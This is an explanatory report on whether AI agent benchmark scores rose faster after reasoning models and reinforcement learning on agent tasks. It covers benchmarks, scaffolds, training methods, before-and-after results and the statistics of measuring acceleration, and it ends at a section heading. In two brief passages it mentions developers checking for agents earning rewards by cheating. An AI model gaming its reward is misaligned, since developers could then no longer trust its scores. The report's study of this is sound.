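# Whether progress on AI agent benchmarks accelerated after reasoning models and reinforcement learning on agent tasks

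## What are agent benchmarks, and what changed in late 2024 and 2025?

An AI agent is a language model that receives an instruction and then works in a loop, choosing an action (such as a click, a search or a call to a piece of software), reading the result and choosing again until it stops. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of multi-step tasks on which researchers score agents by the share they complete. Agents do these tasks on a website, a desktop or a database, and researchers mark the outcome instead of the reply to a question, which is what they mark in an ordinary test of a language model.

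Between September 2024 and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that reason at length before they act, models trained directly on agent tasks, and models that were both. Scores on many agent benchmarks rose quickly in the same period. Whether, and by how much, scores rose faster than before is a separate question from what caused the rise, and both answers depend on what the benchmarks measure.

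### One task, from instruction to check

OSWorld is a benchmark of tasks on full desktop operating systems such as Ubuntu and Windows. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reproduces one of these tasks. A user wants to learn Python and has already saved the week 0 lecture slides from a course website. The agent must download the PDFs for the other weeks into the folder open on the screen without changing the file names.

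OpenAI's agent works on this task from screenshots. Software takes a screenshot and adds it to the model's input. The model writes out some reasoning about what the screen shows and what to do next, then issues a click, a scroll or some typing. The software carries out that action and takes another screenshot. In a typical run, the agent might go through the course page link by link, save one file to the wrong place, and spend several steps moving it. The run ends when the model marks the task complete or runs out of steps. A separate program then checks whether the right lecture slides are in the right folder under the right names, regardless of what the agent reported.

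The environment consists of the desktop, its files, the browser and the checking program. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and step limit. The scaffold usually affects the results. OpenAI's prompt for the lecture-slide task included tips to copy and paste text instead of retyping it, stay on the website that was already open, proceed without asking for confirmation, and declare the task infeasible if it was. In the consumer product, the same model stops to ask before it does anything sensitive. OpenAI also found that its agent completed more OSWorld tasks when it allowed more steps. A published score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, although charts usually show only the model's name.

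Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of agentic reasoning, put the loop into a formula. Write $h_t$ for the history at step $t$ (everything the agent has observed, thought and done so far), $z_t$ for the reasoning it writes next, and $a_t$ for the action that follows. Then

$$\pi(z_t, a_t \mid h_t) = \pi_{\text{reason}}(z_t \mid h_t)\cdot \pi_{\text{exec}}(a_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

The left side is the probability that the agent, given its history, produces that thought and that action. It equals the probability of the thought given the history, times the probability of the action given the history and the thought. The formula omits the true state of the environment because the agent never sees all of it. For example, a screenshot does not show what is inside a closed folder. The two factors correspond to two ways an agent can improve. It can think more usefully before it acts, or it can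 turn a sound thought into the correct action more often. Training on whole agent tasks can improve both.

### Four kinds of benchmark

Early tests of tool use checked whether a model had written a valid call with the right arguments. According to Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, benchmarks now check whether the agent completes the whole task in an interactive environment, and some also check whether it follows the rules. Such tests are popular in four areas: web research, website operation, conversational tool use, and desktop use, where the benchmark is OSWorld.

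BrowseComp tests web research with questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check. An invented example is "What is the name of the woman who wrote a doctoral thesis on freshwater snails in the 1990s, later played in a folk band, and shares a surname with a Norwegian prime minister?" No single search will find her, so the agent has to list candidates and test each against the clues, perhaps over dozens of pages. Grading the answer only requires comparing it with a stored name.

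WebArena tests how well agents operate websites. The tester hosts copies of open-source sites, including an online shop, the shop's administration pages and a discussion forum. Unlike live sites, these copies do not change between one agent's attempt and the next. A typical task would be to use the administration pages to find which product sold best in a given year. Other tasks require a change to a site, such as a new forum post, and the checker looks for that change on the site itself.

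In tau-bench, the agent plays a customer-service representative for a shop or an airline. It talks to a customer, uses software tools to look up and change records, and has to follow a written company policy. For example, when a customer asks to cancel a flight that the policy does not allow to be cancelled, the agent succeeds if the booking is still there at the end, even if the customer insisted. The customer is also a language model, which makes it part of the environment and a source of error. When OpenAI (2025) reported tau-bench results for its o3 model, it noted that the simulated shoppers made mistakes. It also said it had run some of the tests with a newer model as the customer because that model followed instructions better.

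### What the laboratories released

Agents predate all the models covered here. Hu and colleagues date the first wave to 2022 and 2023, when researchers got unmodified models to act through prompts alone. The best-known method, ReAct, had the model alternate between a written thought, an action and an observation. Developers then trained models on recorded examples of tool use, and from 2024 they increasingly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Agents commonly wrote short thoughts before each action well before late 2024, but developers train reasoning models to write long intermediate reasoning before they answer or act.

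| Date | Release | Reasoned at length? | Trained on agent tasks, by its maker's account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | Yes | No such claim |
| 22 October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with computer use (Anthropic) | No | Yes, on a few simple programs; method not named |
| 23 January 2025 | Operator (OpenAI) | Reasoned before acting; length not stated | Yes, partly by reinforcement learning |
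| 2 February 2025 | Deep research (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes, by reinforcement learning |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes, by reinforcement learning on tool use |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Yes, as a model of the o3 family | Yes, according to press coverage of the launch |

O1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet come closest to separating reasoning from reinforcement learning on agent tasks. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that reinforcement learning taught o1 to refine its chain of thought, and that its results improved both with more of this training and with more time spent thinking on each problem. The evidence came from mathematics, science and programming. O1-preview was poorly equipped to act as an agent because OpenAI (2024) released it without web browsing or function calling, the standard way for developers to let a model operate external software.

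Claude 3.5 Sonnet was nearly the reverse case. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) compared it with "reasoning models like OpenAI o1-preview" and introduced its ability to operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, the model trained on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. Anthropic was surprised at how quickly the model then generalized to other software. Anthropic also called it critical that the model learn to count pixels accurately, because it has to work out how many pixels to move the cursor. Neither announcement names reinforcement learning as the training method.

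In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent for carrying out tasks on websites. Its model was built from GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), supervised learning on specialised data taught the model to read screens and click accurately, and reinforcement learning added reasoning, error correction and the ability to adapt to unexpected events. OpenAI warned that the model struggled with interfaces it had rarely seen in training, whereas Anthropic was surprised at how well its own model generalised. OpenAI later replaced Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3, a reasoning model.

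OpenAI's deep research, which searches the web and writes reports, combined a reasoning model with reinforcement learning on agent tasks from the start. *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes a version of o3 that OpenAI trained end to end by reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, with the methods it had used for o1. When OpenAI released o3 itself in April, it said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to use tools and to reason about when to use them.

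There is less evidence about how OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes it as a model in the o3 family that combines deep research and Operator, with a terminal for running code and access to outside data sources such as Google Drive. TechRadar, covering the launch event, reported that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach it which tool to pick. That is easy to believe given how OpenAI trained Operator and deep research, but a press report is weaker evidence than the company's written accounts of those two systems.

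Either of two dates could separate the period before these changes from the period after. The first is 12 September 2024, when o1-preview came out. The second is 1 January 2025, just before the first products that a laboratory described as trained by reinforcement learning on agent tasks. The January date is a less clear dividing line because Anthropic had already trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by some method, to operate computers.

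### Why a steeper slope does not name its cause

Along with long reasoning and agent training, those ten months brought a large increase in agents' test-time compute, the computation used while a model works on a task. Deep research took 5 to 30 minutes per query, and OpenAI called it "very compute intensive". Its pass rate on expert-level tasks rose as OpenAI allowed it more tool calls. For o3, OpenAI reported a further order-of-magnitude increase in both training compute and inference-time reasoning. o3 therefore combined more training, longer thinking and new tool skills in one release.

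Scaffolds also changed. According to Anthropic, developers had previously made tools fit the model by building custom environments with specially designed tools. Computer use let a model work with the same screens people use, which gave it access to almost any program. ChatGPT agent went further and gave one model a visual browser, a terminal and data connections. Some tasks become possible just because the model has the right tool.

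GPT-4o and deep research differ in their underlying model, length of reasoning, training on browsing, available tools and time allowed. A large performance gap between them would show that the combination of these changes works, but not how much each one contributed.

The same difficulty arises for AI progress in general. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, fitted eight candidate curves to each of four measures of capability and compared how well they predicted later data. Three measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up: Epoch's composite index of many benchmarks, an index of mathematics tests, and the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Each of the three was best described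 by two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a jump between them. The line for reasoning models was roughly two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, built from a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration.

Epoch AI did not attribute the acceleration to reasoning alone, because greater inference compute, heavier use of reinforcement learning and the writing of long reasoning all arrived within the same few months. It also warned that its three accelerating measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily verify an answer and reinforcement learning has a clear signal. Tasks such as using a shop's website or handling a difficult airline customer may be different. They also have automatic checks, at least within a benchmark, which is some reason to expect the speed-up to extend to them, but benchmark results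 are needed to show whether it does.

### The rival readings

This report tests whether agents improved faster on these four kinds of task after the break than before it. One possible explanation for the steep rise is that the new training methods raised the rate at which agents gained ability. If so, the speed-up should appear on tasks that have not changed since before September 2024, on benchmarks from unrelated groups, and among agents that work under similar limits on steps and cost. Even that pattern could reflect a single jump, after which progress returns to its old rate, rather than a lasting acceleration. Epoch AI found signs of both a jump and a steeper slope, but some benchmarks may not show both.

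On the other reading, ability grew at much the same rate throughout, and the way people measured it made it look faster. Reporting scores as percentages can be enough to create this effect. Suppose an agent's odds of success start at 1 to 27 and triple every six months. Its scores will be roughly 4%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The half-yearly gain rises from 6 points to 15 and then to 25, so if a new training method arrives when the score is 10%, progress will seem to speed up sharply even though the odds are growing at the same rate as before. Later the gains shrink again, and the agent will seem to have stalled.

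Spending can have a similar effect. If developers allow each new agent more steps, searches and minutes, scores rise partly because each attempt costs more. More frequent releases can add to the impression, since a chart that counts by release looks steeper when releases are closer together. Epoch AI interpolated between releases to guard against this, and its main conclusions held. Researchers also tend to build a new benchmark once models are good enough to make it interesting, and a benchmark introduced in the middle of a change has few or no earlier results to compare with. For example, OpenAI published BrowseComp in April 2025, two months after it launched deep research.

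Both readings can be partly true of a single benchmark. Agents may have gained ability faster in 2025 while their developers also gave them ten times as many steps, and a chart of best scores shows only the combined effect.

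## How does reinforcement learning on agent tasks raise scores?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own complete attempts at a task, which researchers call rollouts. It requires only a task, somewhere to attempt it and a way to check the result, while training on demonstrations requires a record of someone doing the task well.

### One round of training

*WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained small open models to operate WebArena's copied websites. Each training round went roughly as follows.

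1. Software picks a task from the training set, such as finding a shop's best-selling product.
2. The model makes a group of rollouts at that task. Each starts from the same page, in a separate browser with its own cookies. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the rollouts soon diverge.
3. WebArena's checking program gives each rollout a reward of 1 if it completed the task and 0 if it did not.
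4. Software compares each reward with the others in the group. The result is that rollout's advantage.
5. An update to the model's weights makes the actions in above-average rollouts more likely and those in below-average rollouts less likely.

For rollout $i$ in a group of $G$, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

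If 2 of 8 rollouts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. If 7 of the 8 had succeeded, each success would get +0.38 and the one failure −2.65, so each rare outcome moves the model more than each common one.

This calculation is the core of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many laboratories use with small changes. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the same group would yield +0.75 and −0.25. Dividing gives relatively more weight to tasks the model nearly always fails or completes.

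During each update, the training software calculates the ratio of each token's probability under the new weights to its probability under the weights that produced the rollout (a token is a word or part of a word). It clips this ratio so that one lucky batch cannot change the model too much. A separate penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself.

Most of the text in a web rollout comes from the pages the model reads. Wei and colleagues report that one page of HTML can contain thousands of tokens, while their models wrote roughly 40 to 140 tokens per turn. They therefore calculate the loss, the quantity that training minimises, on the action tokens alone. If page tokens were included, a successful rollout would train the model to reproduce HTML it does not control, and the few tokens it wrote to choose the right link would contribute little to the training signal.

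### Tasks that teach nothing

When every rollout in a group succeeds, or every one fails, each reward equals the group mean. All the advantages are then zero, so the model learns nothing about the task from those rollouts, despite the computer time spent on them.

This is a serious problem for a weak model. Wei and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, without first training it on demonstrations. Its success rate started at 6.1% and ended slightly lower. The model often produced malformed actions, such as a command with a missing argument, and rarely earned a reward. With 8 rollouts per task and a 6.1% chance of success on each, about 60% of groups would contain no success. At 20%, which the same model reached after training on demonstrations, that share falls to about 17%. Both figures assume that all tasks are equally hard. Because tasks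 vary in difficulty, the real shares would be higher.

Developers therefore usually teach the basics by demonstration. *OpenWebRL* (2026) first trains a small model on recorded attempts by a stronger one, because small general-purpose models often lack the knowledge to operate a live browser. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a stronger model attempted 5,000 travel-planning cases, and 1,198 successful, correctly formatted attempts became demonstrations for the agent. The agent then went through reinforcement learning on about 1,000 other tasks, with easy, medium and hard tasks in a 4:3:3 ratio. Each task had 8 rollouts of up to 60 tool calls.

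The right difficulty for training tasks changes as the agent improves. In *WebRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a language model write new tasks based on those their agent had just failed. They kept the tasks on which a second network, the critic, estimated the agent's chance of success at between 0.05 and 0.75. They also tested which actions from past successes were worth training on again. After one phase of training, the agent scored 31.5% when they reused actions it found moderately predictable, 27.9% when they reused only the most predictable ones and 23.0% when they reused only the least predictable.

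### Long rollouts and credit

In the group-relative method, every action in a rollout gets the same advantage. If an agent takes nine correct steps towards a product and then reports the wrong name, the update makes all ten steps less likely, a problem Qi and colleagues describe. Likewise, a pointless detour becomes more likely if the rollout succeeds. These errors in credit tend to cancel over enough rollouts, since the same detour will also appear in failures, but longer tasks need more rollouts and each rollout takes more compute.

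A critic can help by estimating the chance of success after each step. If a click raises the estimate from 0.3 to 0.6, training can credit that click even if the agent later fails. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) compares GRPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that uses a critic, on an agent that operates websites, desktops and phones from screenshots. PPO earned higher rewards and fluctuated less. However, the critic's early estimates were often negatively correlated with the actual rewards, so ByteDance had to train the critic separately first. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) also argues for critics in web research, where an agent may reach a good report partly by luck after many searches. Hu and colleagues still list credit assignment over long tasks as an unsolved problem.

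### Where the tasks come from

WebArena contains only 812 tasks, and researchers need to keep some of them for testing, so developers have to create more tasks to train agents at scale. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) defines a task as a problem, an environment and a verification system, any of which can be faulty. Several agents attempt each new task, and another agent then inspects the environment and the attempts for factual errors, checks that do not match the instructions, and ways to earn the reward by cheating.

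To create training questions for web research, ByteDance starts with the answer. Software takes a subject from a source such as Wikipedia and lists facts about it. A language model then removes the most revealing facts and makes the others vaguer. In one resulting question, the agent must name the record label that signed a band identified only by clues such as the towns its founding members came from and the agency that discovered it. Another method follows links between pages and uses each answer as a clue in the next question. ByteDance discards questions that a model can answer from memory or with a single search. The remaining questions closely resemble those in BrowseComp, so an agent may practise that benchmark's form of question without seeing its actual questions.

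Tool use is easier to simulate. Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) treats each simulated environment as a database that the agent can read and change, so software can build many different ones automatically. DeepSeek also trains its model on real failures. Its employees report cases where the model went wrong, and its software recreates the tools, user behaviour and conditions that led to the failure so the model can try again.

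Parallel rollouts on copied websites can interfere with each other if they share a server. For example, one agent might delete a forum post that another is looking for. *WEBSERV* (2025) raises this objection to Wei and colleagues' set-up, in which each rollout has its own browser but not its own server. ByteDance used ordinary websites for some of its training. A model that can read images listed the main functions of 690 sites and turned them into tasks. These tasks had no answer key, so UI-TARS-2 itself judged success from the history of the attempt and its last five screenshots. On 300 attempts labelled by people, its judgements had an F1 score of 83.8 (a measure that combines missed successes and false alarms, with 100 as perfect). It too often accepted failures as successes, but ByteDance argues that training still worked because a failed attempt usually contains many correct steps.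 ByteDance also inspected the rewards by hand and found no substantial cheating.

Desktop tasks need whole virtual machines. ByteDance used several thousand, running Windows, Ubuntu and Android. Some rollouts take much longer than others, so ByteDance's system updates the model as soon as enough have finished and lets the rest continue into later rounds.

Real environments are more faithful but slower, more expensive and less stable. Live search results change from day to day, and every search costs money. Alibaba therefore tests its training methods on a local simulation of the web and moves to the real web for the final stage.

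### What laboratories disclose about scale

*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports more than 1,800 synthetic environments and 85,000 prompts for agent training, compared with the 647 training tasks that Wei and colleagues had. DeepSeek also used more than 10% as much computation for post-training as for pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Besides agent training, that figure also includes reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and general reasoning, which DeepSeek runs together with agent tasks in one stage.

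DeepSeek explains the spending by saying that proprietary models had recently improved much faster than open ones, and that open developers had put too little computation into post-training. This is a competitor's diagnosis, not a measurement of what the proprietary laboratories spent.

### Scores before and after

The best evidence on what reinforcement learning adds comes from tests of the same model at each stage of its training. Most of these comparisons use WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 human-checked WebArena tasks.

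| Study | Model | Benchmark | Before agent training | After demonstrations | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | WebArena-Lite | 4.8% | 20.6% | 42.4% |
| Qi and colleagues | GLM-4-9B | WebArena-Lite | 6.1% | 22.4% | 43.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | WebArena-Lite | 12.7% | 23.0% | 49.1% |
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | WebArena-Lite | 6.1% | 20.0% | 33.9% |
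| Wei and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | WebArena-Lite | 8.5% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* | UI-TARS-2 | OSWorld (desktop) | – | 43.0% | 47.5% |
| *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* | UI-TARS-2 | Online-Mind2Web (websites) | – | 83.7% | 88.2% |
| *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* | UI-TARS-2 | AndroidWorld (phones) | – | 64.6% | 73.3% |

On WebArena-Lite, reinforcement learning raised the scores of agents already trained on demonstrations by 14 to 26 percentage points. The benchmark has 165 tasks, so chance alone can move a score by about 7 points either way. The gains are too large to be explained by chance, but the difference between the two Llama-3.1-8B agents (42.4% and 44.8%) is only four tasks and could be.

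Much of the improvement seems to come from agents learning to recover when they get stuck. Qi and colleagues found that models trained only on demonstrations repeated some actions too often, and could keep scrolling down a table without making progress, but did this much less after reinforcement learning. When a map search for a pharmacy within a 20-minute walk of a university returned nothing useful, the agent learned to search for a pharmacy near the university instead. Demonstrations of people doing a task correctly contain few such recoveries, because people rarely make the mistakes the model makes.

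The training method also makes a large difference. Starting from the same Llama-3.1-8B model trained on demonstrations, Qi and colleagues got 23.0% by imitating only successful attempts and 30.3% with DigiRL, an earlier reinforcement learning method that uses a fixed set of tasks. Their own method, which keeps adding suitable tasks, got 42.4%. Training only on successful attempts can still work well in other conditions. *WebGym* (2026) used it with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads screenshots, but had the agent make new attempts as it improved. It reports a rise from 26.2% to 42.9% on its own test tasks.

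UI-TARS-2 gained less, between 4.5 and 8.7 points. The benchmarks have only 116 to 369 tasks, so no single gain is far beyond what chance could produce, but the rise in all three scores is better evidence of improvement. Two things probably explain the small gains. UI-TARS-2 started as a much larger and stronger model, with fewer easy errors left to fix. Its supervised baseline had also already benefited from reinforcement learning, because ByteDance trains in cycles and adds successful attempts from one cycle's reinforcement learning to the next cycle's demonstrations. The comparison therefore measures only what the last round added.

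UI-TARS-2 is closer to the record-setting agents than the WebArena models are. It would probably be a mistake to extrapolate a 20-point gain from an 8-billion-parameter model to the best agents of 2025.

### How much of the gain belongs to something else?

Training on demonstrations accounts for much of the gain. In Qi and colleagues' smaller Llama model, demonstrations added 16 points and reinforcement learning added 22. But demonstrations multiplied that model's odds of success by about five, while reinforcement learning multiplied them by about three. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the factors were about two for demonstrations and three for reinforcement learning. Both stages are needed, and which one appears to contribute more depends on the starting model and on whether gains are measured in points or odds.

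Companies can also train agent behaviour into a model before either stage. Alibaba calls this mid-training. The model continues to predict text, as in pre-training, but the text now includes many synthetic plans, tool calls and decisions. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) compares models with and without agentic mid-training after giving both the same later training. It reports that performance on a test of agent skills rose by more than 6% over 340 billion tokens of mid-training, and that the benefit carried over to the finished models. A developer that uses mid-training but credits the whole gain to reinforcement learning therefore overstates the effect of reinforcement learning. Tongyi DeepResearch scored 43.4% on BrowseComp after mid-training, demonstrations and reinforcement learning, but that final score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

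A better base model also helps, but in these experiments it helped less than reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-70B beat the 8-billion-parameter version by about 7 points when both had reinforcement learning, but the smaller model with reinforcement learning beat the larger one trained only on demonstrations by 19. A stronger general model can come close to the best trained agent without practising on the benchmark's sites. OpenAI's o3, given only a prompt, scored 39.4% in Wei and colleagues' tests, about 5 points below their best agent. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to train o3 to use tools, so the result supports general training over practice on particular websites but isn't evidence against reinforcement learning.

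A deeper version of the base-model argument is that reinforcement learning mainly finds and strengthens what a model can already do. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) supports part of it. DeepSeek's base model was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, so it could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. The failed run without demonstrations also fits, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to strengthen. UI-TARS-2's results on 15 browser games are more mixed. Reinforcement learning raised the average from 44% to 60% of a human player's score, and in one puzzle game the agent's score rose from zero to 0.7, against 5.5 for a human. ByteDance interprets progress in games the agent could barely play as a real increase in ability. In a few other games the agent stopped improving, which ByteDance attributes to the limits of the original model. Both interpretations can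 be true, because an agent may solve new problems by combining skills it already has.

Changes outside the model can raise scores just as much. Wei and colleagues changed the prompt for OpenAI's o4-mini so that the model wrote out its thinking in a set format before acting. Its score rose from 15.9% to 36.9% without further training, though it took about twice as many turns per task. The same prompt change explains why Llama-3.1-8B has two starting scores in the table. UI-TARS-2 scored 7.0% on BrowseComp when it could only operate the screen, and 29.6% when it could also use tools such as a terminal.

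Context management, meaning how the scaffold chooses what text to keep in the model's input during a long task, is harder to separate out. A model can take in only so much text at once, and a few dozen web pages may exceed the limit. Tongyi DeepResearch has a mode that replaces the full history with the question, a running summary and the latest action and result. Wei and colleagues replace old pages with short placeholders. *QUEST* (2026), a paper on a family of open research agents, presents context management as one part of a recipe that also includes synthetic tasks, mid-training, demonstrations and reinforcement learning. Without context management, a long rollout may not fit in memory, so the method used partly determines which tasks an agent can train on.

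Even for one model on one benchmark, the gain from reinforcement learning can depend on the demonstrations used before it. Wei and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B scored 20.0% after training on ordinary demonstrations and 24.5% after training on demonstrations with long written reasoning. Reinforcement learning then added 14 points to the first model, bringing it to 33.9%, but only 6 to the second, bringing it to 30.3%. They suggest that the long-reasoning model had settled into fixed patterns and explored less. The final gap is only six tasks, which is too small to conclude that long reasoning hurts.

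### Do the gains carry over?

If agents improve only on tasks like those they trained on, a higher score on one benchmark may be little evidence that agents have improved in general. The WebArena-Lite experiments are a weak test of whether improvement carries over to other tasks, because the 165 test tasks, though not in the training set, use the same five websites as the 647 training tasks. An agent that learned where GitLab, a site for sharing code, keeps its settings would do better on the test without getting better at using an unfamiliar site. During reinforcement learning, Wei and colleagues' Llama agent rose from 6.7% to 56.7% on the GitLab tasks and fell from 33.3% to 23.1% on the map tasks.

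*UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* has stronger evidence. Most of the website and information-seeking tasks in the model's reinforcement learning took place in a browser, yet its scores also rose on desktop and phone benchmarks. The model had learned to use desktops and phones in earlier training stages, so browser practice probably improved those existing skills. It is less certain that the browser training caused the gains because the finished agent combines the weights of several models that ByteDance trained separately, including one that practised with files and terminals.

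In another, simpler experiment, ByteDance trained one agent to find information using only the screen, and a second to do so with the screen alone half the time and with extra tools the other half. The second agent did better on screen-only tasks, despite about half as much practice at them. What it learned with the tools evidently helped it work without them.

Transfer can also fail for reasons unrelated to the task. Desktop agents usually wait two or three seconds between an action and the next screenshot. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, cut that delay to at most 28 milliseconds and found that faster desktops could make agents slower overall. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot taken before the window appeared, and did nothing until it requested another screenshot 5.8 seconds later. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute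 the problem to the models not having been trained on desktops that respond at different speeds.

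## How can an acceleration in benchmark scores be measured?

The training experiments compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Determining whether the best agents improved faster after 2024 requires comparing scores from many different models over several years. The answer depends on what counts as faster and on the scale used, and a short series of scores can fit more than one answer.

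### Accelerations and jumps

An acceleration means that agents improve more per year after some date than before it, whereas a jump is a single gain after which they improve at their old rate.

Suppose agents gain 0.5 units of ability a year, and a new training method adds a one-time gain of 1 unit. Agents then gain 1.5 units in the year after the method arrives, three times as much as in the year before, and 0.5 units in the following year. Comparing only the years just before and just after the method's arrival would show a threefold acceleration, even though the underlying rate stayed at 0.5 units a year.

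A trend with room for both kinds of change at a break date $T$ looks like this:

$$y_t = c + r\,t + J\,D_t + g\,D_t\,(t - T)$$

Here $y_t$ is the score at time $t$ on the analyst's chosen scale, $c$ is the starting level and $r$ is the yearly gain before the break. $D_t$ is 0 before the break and 1 after it. $J$ is the size of the jump and $g$ is the change in the yearly gain, so acceleration means that $g$ is above zero. In the example, $J$ is 1 and $g$ is 0. Analysts need scores from well after the break to distinguish a jump from a change in the yearly gain, because a large $J$ and a large $g$ produce similar charts for the first few months.

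Some tests leave out $J$. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two lines that have to meet at the break, so a jump in the data can only appear as a steeper second line. In its later comparison of eight curves, Epoch AI gave reasoning models a separate line that could differ in both starting level and slope.

### Percentage points and log-odds

Percentage points are easy to interpret. A five-point gain on WebArena's 812 tasks means about 41 more tasks completed. But the difficulty of gaining a point depends on the agent's current score. An agent at 2% fails most tasks by a wide margin, so a modest improvement in ability lets it complete only a few more. An agent at 50% is close to completing many of the tasks it still fails, so the same improvement raises its score much more.

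Item response theory, a branch of statistics developed for human exams, puts this into a formula:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}$$

The symbol $\theta$ is the agent's ability and $b$ is the task's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the agent succeeds half the time. The task's discrimination, $a$, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The graph of the formula against ability is an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve.

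A steady rise in ability $\theta$ gives a straight line when scores are plotted as log-odds. If $p$ is the probability of success, the log-odds are $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which equals $a(\theta - b)$ in this model. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 88% is about 2 and 12% is about −2. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

The table follows an imaginary agent that starts at 2% and gains exactly 1 log-odds unit every year.

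| Year | Log-odds | Score | Gain that year, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.89 | 2.0% | – |
| 1 | −2.89 | 5.3% | 3 |
| 2 | −1.89 | 13.1% | 8 |
| 3 | −0.89 | 29.1% | 16 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 52.7% | 24 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 75.2% | 22 |
| 6 | 2.11 | 89.2% | 14 |
| 7 | 3.11 | 95.7% | 7 |

Although nothing accelerates in this example, a new training method released at the end of year 2 would seem to have made progress 3.6 times as fast, because the agent gained 5.6 points a year over the two years before and 19.8 points a year over the two years after. A method released at the end of year 5 would seem to have cut the rate of progress by more than half.

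A benchmark's discrimination, $a$, also affects how quickly its scores rise. With $a$ at 1, an agent's ability must increase by 4.4 units for its score to go from 10% to 90%. With $a$ at 3, the increase is only 1.5 units. If ability grows by one unit a year, that rise takes more than four years on the first benchmark and about 18 months on the second, so a rapid rise in scores is weak evidence of fast progress. Rates in log-odds also depend on $a$, so a rate on WebArena is not comparable with one on OSWorld. The ratio of the rates before and after a break on a single benchmark can be compared across benchmarks, because $a$ cancels out.

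*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. It applies the same formula to average scores on whole benchmarks, and uses 1,324 scores to jointly estimate an ability for each of 179 models and a difficulty and discrimination for each of 38 benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, since halving every discrimination $a$ and doubling every ability and difficulty would predict the same scores. The paper fixes the scale by setting one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its discrimination to 1.

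### Where log-odds mislead

Log-odds exaggerate small differences at the ends of the scale. On WebArena, going from 16 successes, a score of about 2%, to 20 would raise the log-odds by 0.23, while four more successes at 50% would raise them by only 0.02. A lucky run early in a benchmark's history can therefore distort the estimated rate of progress in the "before" period.

Faulty tasks distort the log-odds of high scores. If 8% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible or have broken checks, an agent scoring 88% has nearly reached the ceiling, but its log-odds are only 2.0. Measured against a ceiling of 92%, they are 3.1. Epoch AI corrected for this in its index of unusual machine-learning problems by subtracting the score expected from guessing and dividing by the range between that score and the ceiling. This correction requires a good estimate of the ceiling, and many agent benchmarks don't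 have one.

A wide spread of task difficulty also makes the relationship between ability and the score's log-odds curve. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks have a difficulty of −2 and half have a difficulty of 2, all with $a$ at 1. As ability rises from 0 to 2, the score goes from 50% to 74% and its log-odds rise by 1.05. As ability rises from 2 to 4, the score goes from 74% to 94% and its log-odds rise by 1.69. Progress in log-odds appears to speed up by 60%, even though ability grew steadily.

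Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that no existing measure of AI has true intervals, in the way that one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. The intervals come from the logistic formula, and other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores just as well. Lewis adds that even a perfect scale of answering maths questions would not be a scale of being good at maths. Lewis is right, and this limits what any rate can mean. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that agents' odds of completing a fixed set of tasks grew faster after a date than before it, because that claim is about the tasks themselves.

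### Time horizon

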